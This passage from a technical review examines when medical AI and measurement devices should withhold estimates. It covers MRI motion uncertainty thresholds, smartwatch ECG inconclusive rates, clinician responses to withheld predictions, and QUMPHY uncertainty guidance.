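Here k(x, x) is the variance before training, k(x) lists the similarities between x and the 20 training examples, K contains the similarities among those examples, I is the identity matrix and σₙ² is the noise variance. The second term is the amount by which training reduces the variance. With a single training example, a variance of 1 before training and a noise variance of 0.04, the predicted variance is 0.04 for an identical measurement, 0.76 for one with a similarity of 0.5, and 1 for one with no similarity. The formula does not include the training motions, so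 once the settings are fixed, the variance measures how unfamiliar the breathing is and can detect errors only if they come from unfamiliarity.

Huttinga and colleagues combined the variances of the motion's main components into one number and set the rejection threshold at the 95th percentile of that number in the training data. The system should then wrongly reject about 5% of estimates, as long as the patient breathes as they did when the training data were collected.

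The first test of the rule used a simulated body, with training on normal breathing followed by a switch to chest-only breathing, abdomen-only breathing or a gradual drift. Rejection reduced the largest error from almost 6 mm to 1.31 mm. The correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.99 for the first two patterns and 0.90 for the drift. Both values are higher than even perfect uncertainties can achieve when errors are random and bell-shaped. The simulation contained little noise, so most of the error probably came from unfamiliar breathing, which is what the variance measures.

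The true motion was unknown in the five healthy volunteers, so the researchers could only check whether rejections coincided with unusual movement. Two volunteers moved on purpose, and the system rejected many estimates while they did. One of them then settled in a slightly different position, but the rejections did not reflect this change.

The threshold also went out of date within a single session. In most volunteers the uncertainty rose gradually over about ten minutes, probably because their organs shifted. By then, the system was rejecting almost every estimate at the end of one volunteer's exhalations. Raising the threshold would have reduced the rejections, but only by accepting estimates from an outdated model. Huttinga and colleagues suggest treating a long run of rejections as a sign that the model needs updating.

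They made 69 estimates a second and rejected an estimate only if its uncertainty and that of the 13 before it all exceeded the threshold. This prevents brief false alarms but delays a rejection by about a fifth of a second. A radiation machine can safely respond to a rejection by waiting, though a longer session gives the organs more time to shift.

### Inconclusive results from watches and rings

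Consumer ECG devices provide much more evidence on rejection in use. They record a single-lead ECG and report atrial fibrillation, a normal rhythm or no classification. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* (Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 studies and found an inconclusive rate of 15%. Rates vary widely around that average. In an early study of the Kardia Band, summarised in *Atrial Fibrillation and Atrial Flutter Detection Using Deep Learning*, the algorithm could not read 57 of 169 recordings (34%). *Wearable and Portable Electrocardiographic Devices as Modern Cardiac Telemetry Solutions in Pediatrics* reports that smartwatches gave inconclusive classifications for 23% to 38% of recordings in children.

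Three studies that compared devices with a 12-lead ECG show how much the handling of unclassified results matters. *Accuracy and clinical relevance of the single-lead Apple Watch electrocardiogram* (Pepplinkhuizen, Hoeksema and colleagues, 2022) tested 74 patients scheduled for cardioversion, an electric shock that restores a normal rhythm. *Diagnostic performance of single-lead electrocardiograms from the Apple watch and CART ring* (Briosa e Gala, Sharp and colleagues, 2025) tested both devices on 483 heart patients at three British hospitals. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch* evaluated a Withings watch on 262 recordings. In the table, "all" means that unclassified results count as errors.

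| Device and patients | No classification | Sensitivity, answered | Sensitivity, all | Specificity, answered | Specificity, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch, cardioversion | 27.9% | 93.5% | 66.2% | 100% | 73.4% |
| Apple Watch, British hospitals | 20.1% | 84.8% | 69.1% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| CART ring, British hospitals | 1.9% | 86.4% | 84.6% | 91.2% | 89.9% |
| Withings watch | 6.9% (noise only) | 96.3% | 77% | 100% | 96.5% |

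The two sensitivities are linked by the coverage among patients with the disease:

sensitivity, all = sensitivity, answered × share of atrial fibrillation recordings answered

In the cardioversion study, the watch classified 46 of the 65 recordings with atrial fibrillation, 43 of them correctly. That is 93.5% of the classified recordings but 66.2% of all 65. The higher figure applies if every patient eventually gets a usable result, and the lower if nobody follows up unclassified recordings. Apple's own validation study excluded unclassified recordings, which Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues cite as one difference between it and independent studies.

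Physicians in the cardioversion study attributed 12 of 32 poor or inconclusive recordings to noise, nine to a wandering baseline, five to extra heartbeats and four to a weak signal. The patients had rested their arms and had a researcher beside them, so people recording alone at home may get worse recordings.

Heart-rate limits also cause unclassified results. In the British study, 24% of the Apple Watch's unclassified results came from rates below 50 or above 120 beats per minute. A later version of the algorithm raised the upper limit to 150. Because atrial fibrillation often makes the heart beat fast, such limits can withhold a result from the patients who most need one. *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* reports on 1,093 ECGs that patients sent in after a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation. The watch left 31.3% of these unclassified, but the share among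 all the patients' recordings was probably lower, because they sent abnormal and inconclusive results more readily than normal ones. Of the 119 ECGs that the watch labelled only as "high heart rate", 57.1% showed atrial fibrillation.

Apart from these limits, the makers' published explanations do not make clear how the devices decide to reject a recording. Apple's manual attributes inconclusive results to implanted heart devices, other arrhythmias or weak signals, but does not specify whether a signal-quality rule or the classifier's own uncertainty triggers the label. AliveCor's KardiaMobile has separate labels for "unclassified" and "unreadable" recordings. *Performance of a Mobile Single-Lead Electrocardiogram Technology for Atrial Fibrillation Screening* describes its two criteria for diagnosing the rhythm but not its criteria for withholding a diagnosis. The studies of the Withings watch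 and the CART ring do not establish what triggers rejection in those devices either. All these results therefore concern rejection in general and are not evidence for or against rejection by predictive uncertainty.

Many of the rejected recordings are readable. In *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings*, four devices withheld a classification for 16% of 824 recordings, while a different algorithm did so for only 1.2% of them. But a lower rejection rate is not necessarily better. The British study included 24 patients with a regular pulse who had atrial flutter or atrial tachycardia, two related arrhythmias. The Apple Watch withheld a classification for 11 of them and reported a normal rhythm for 12. The CART ring classified all 24, reporting atrial fibrillation for five and no atrial fibrillation for 19. Those 19 reports are literally correct but could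 reassure a patient who needs treatment.

### Repeat recordings and expert review

When a device gives no answer, the obvious response is to record again. Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues repeated the recording up to twice, and the share of poor or inconclusive recordings fell from 24.8% to 11.6% after the second recording and 8.5% after the third. The published sensitivities and specificities imply that all 17 answers gained from the second recording were right, but that three of the four gained from the third were wrong. Four answers is a very small sample, but the researchers also advise against a third recording.

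Repeating a recording until the device gives an answer is risky because it gives the device more chances to accept an unusable signal. Suppose a device wrongly accepts an unusable signal 10% of the time. If the signal stays unusable and the attempts are independent, the chance that the device accepts it within three attempts is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A developer who measures selective risk only on first recordings will not see this increase.

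A physician can read the recording instead. In the cardioversion study, physicians named a rhythm for 34 of the 36 unclassified recordings, and the published counts imply that they were right about 28 (82%). The watch was right about 90 of the 93 recordings it classified, so the unclassified ones were probably harder for people too. Two physicians also agreed less about the unclassified recordings, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.58, compared with 0.69 for all recordings. In the British study, physicians correctly identified the rhythm in 76% of the Apple Watch's unclassified recordings.

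Reviewing inconclusive recordings takes time. In *Evaluation of the introduction of a single-lead ECG device*, Dutch general practitioners were instructed to send an expert panel every recording that was unclassified, unreadable or showed possible atrial fibrillation. If 1,000 patients each record two ECGs a day and 15% are inconclusive, someone must read 300 extra recordings a day. The trial protocol *Mobile phones in cryptogenic strOke patients Bringing sIngle Lead ECGs* allows review on the same or the next working day, so a recording from Friday evening may wait until Monday. That delay may be acceptable when screening for an arrhythmia that comes and goes, but not when monitoring a patient in intensive care.

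A hospital can also plan a different test for rejected cases. De Jong and colleagues describe a proposal by Larsen and colleagues to image blood flow to the heart muscle, which costs more than an ECG, only when an ECG classifier is uncertain.

### Readings that go missing when patients are ill

Recordings without a result matter more because they did not occur at random. The Withings watch labelled 13% of recordings from patients with atrial fibrillation as noise, but fewer than 1% of those from patients with a normal rhythm. Inconclusive results were also more common in people over 65, with an odds ratio of 4.34. Leaving out recordings without a result would make atrial fibrillation look rarer in this group than it was.

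Some patients never produce a recording to reject. *Mobile Single-Lead Electrocardiogram Technology for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* compared 50 stroke patients who used a handheld device with 40 who could not, for unclear reasons. The 40 who could not use it were older (average age 75, against 64) and had had more severe strokes. Accuracy calculated from the recordings would not include these patients.

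Bedside monitoring has a similar weakness, because a deteriorating patient may be agitated, and in shock the vessels of the skin narrow, which weakens the PPG signal. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure is 120 mmHg for 90% of the time and 80 mmHg for the rest, and the monitor shows 95% of readings at the normal pressure but only 50% at the low one. The displayed readings average 117.8 mmHg, close to the true 116, but low readings make up only 5.5% of them instead of 10%. If the withheld readings come in one continuous stretch, the display may omit an entire episode of low pressure.

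The display should distinguish a missing reading from a normal one, and a long gap should prompt someone to check the patient. *Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation* warns, however, that a patient who gets an inconclusive result during atrial fibrillation may feel falsely reassured, which delays diagnosis and treatment.

### How clinicians respond when a system withholds its answer

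Most estimates of the benefit of rejection assume that clinicians handle the rejected cases as well as they would have without the system. If the system answers a share c of cases with accuracy a, and clinicians decide the rest with accuracy h, then

combined accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × h

With c = 0.8, a = 0.95 and h = 0.75, the combined accuracy is 91% if clinicians accept every answer shown. Researchers usually take h from decisions that people made without AI. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) points out that, in one such evaluation, the people labelling the data did not know they were part of a human-AI team. If a notice that the system has withheld its answer lowers h to 0.65, the combined accuracy falls to 89%.

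Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each for any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Each clinician decided three cases alone and then six with AI. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to use a system that withheld potentially harmful predictions and showed a message that the model "defers to you".

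Clinicians working alone chose correctly 62% of the time on conditions where the AI was wrong or the system would have withheld its prediction. This fell to 50% when they saw the AI's predictions. Withholding those predictions restored only part of the lost accuracy, and clinicians left significantly more conditions untreated than when they worked alone. The increase was largest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

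Some clinicians probably took the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, especially when the system still showed predictions for the other conditions. But everyone in that group had first had to confirm that a withheld prediction could have been either positive or negative, so a brief explanation in a manual is unlikely to solve the problem.

In the study, the cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison between working with and without AI, though not the comparison between the two randomised groups. The clinicians were also answering a survey and could not order another test. The conditions were unusually favourable to rejection because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. The system therefore hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right.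 A system that relies on predictive uncertainty would show some wrong predictions and hide more right ones.

When a measurement is rejected, showing clinicians several possible answers may work better than showing none. De Jong and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians diagnose more accurately with a set of possible diagnoses than with the single most likely one and its probability. They also conclude that research on how clinicians interact with uncertainty is lacking, so the best way to display a rejected measurement is still unknown.

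### What current guidance asks for

The most specific guidance for PPG is the *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, published in July 2026 by QUMPHY, a European measurement-science project. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026) wrote it for both device makers and clinicians. They consider a prediction incomplete without an uncertainty, and they don't consider the uncertainty sufficient until someone has checked that it is reliable.

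Harris and colleagues recommend checking reliability separately for each diagnosis, for different sizes of uncertainty and, where it matters, for different levels of signal quality. They advise developers to compare several methods and settings, choose the best compromise between these local checks and accuracy, and inspect plots for ranges in which the model is over- or underconfident. They generally prefer methods that cover both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The reliability of a single measurement's uncertainty matters most to a patient, but they acknowledge that no robust numerical test for this exists.

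The guide gives a guaranteed minimum and an upper bound for the average coverage of conformal prediction intervals. If the recordings are exchangeable and no two calibration scores are tied, average coverage with n calibration recordings is at least the target and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration recordings and a target of 90%, average coverage is therefore between 90% and 91%. These bounds do not determine when a device should withhold an estimate.

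Harris and colleagues answer that question with an example instead of a rule. In the example, a clinician will prescribe a drug if a measurement exceeds a limit. If the whole uncertainty interval lies above the limit, the clinician can start treatment. If the interval includes the limit, the clinician may repeat the measurement or use a more accurate device.

A single uncertainty threshold may not suit every reading. Suppose the limit is 140 mmHg and the errors follow a bell curve. If the estimate is 170 mmHg with a standard deviation of 12, the true pressure has a 99% probability of being above the limit. If the estimate is 143 mmHg with a standard deviation of 6, the probability is only 69%. A device that rejects standard deviations above 10 mmHg would withhold the first estimate, although it is good enough for the decision, and show the second, which is too uncertain. When a reading serves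 one known decision, the probability that the estimate is on the wrong side of the limit is a better basis for rejection than the standard deviation.

Harris and colleagues leave thresholds for keeping or discarding estimates to future work. The project's results are not meant to guide clinical practice directly. For regulatory compliance, the guide refers developers to standards from the European Commission, the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, but it sets no maximum error or minimum coverage.

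According to *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*, the 2023 American and 2024 European cardiology guidelines accept a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a 12-lead ECG or from a wearable's ECG that a physician has reviewed. An alert based on PPG alone is not a diagnosis and should not be the only reason to start anticoagulants. Requiring a physician's review protects patients from high-confidence false alarms, but it doesn't help patients whose device reports a normal rhythm with high confidence, unless somebody has another reason to look at the recording.
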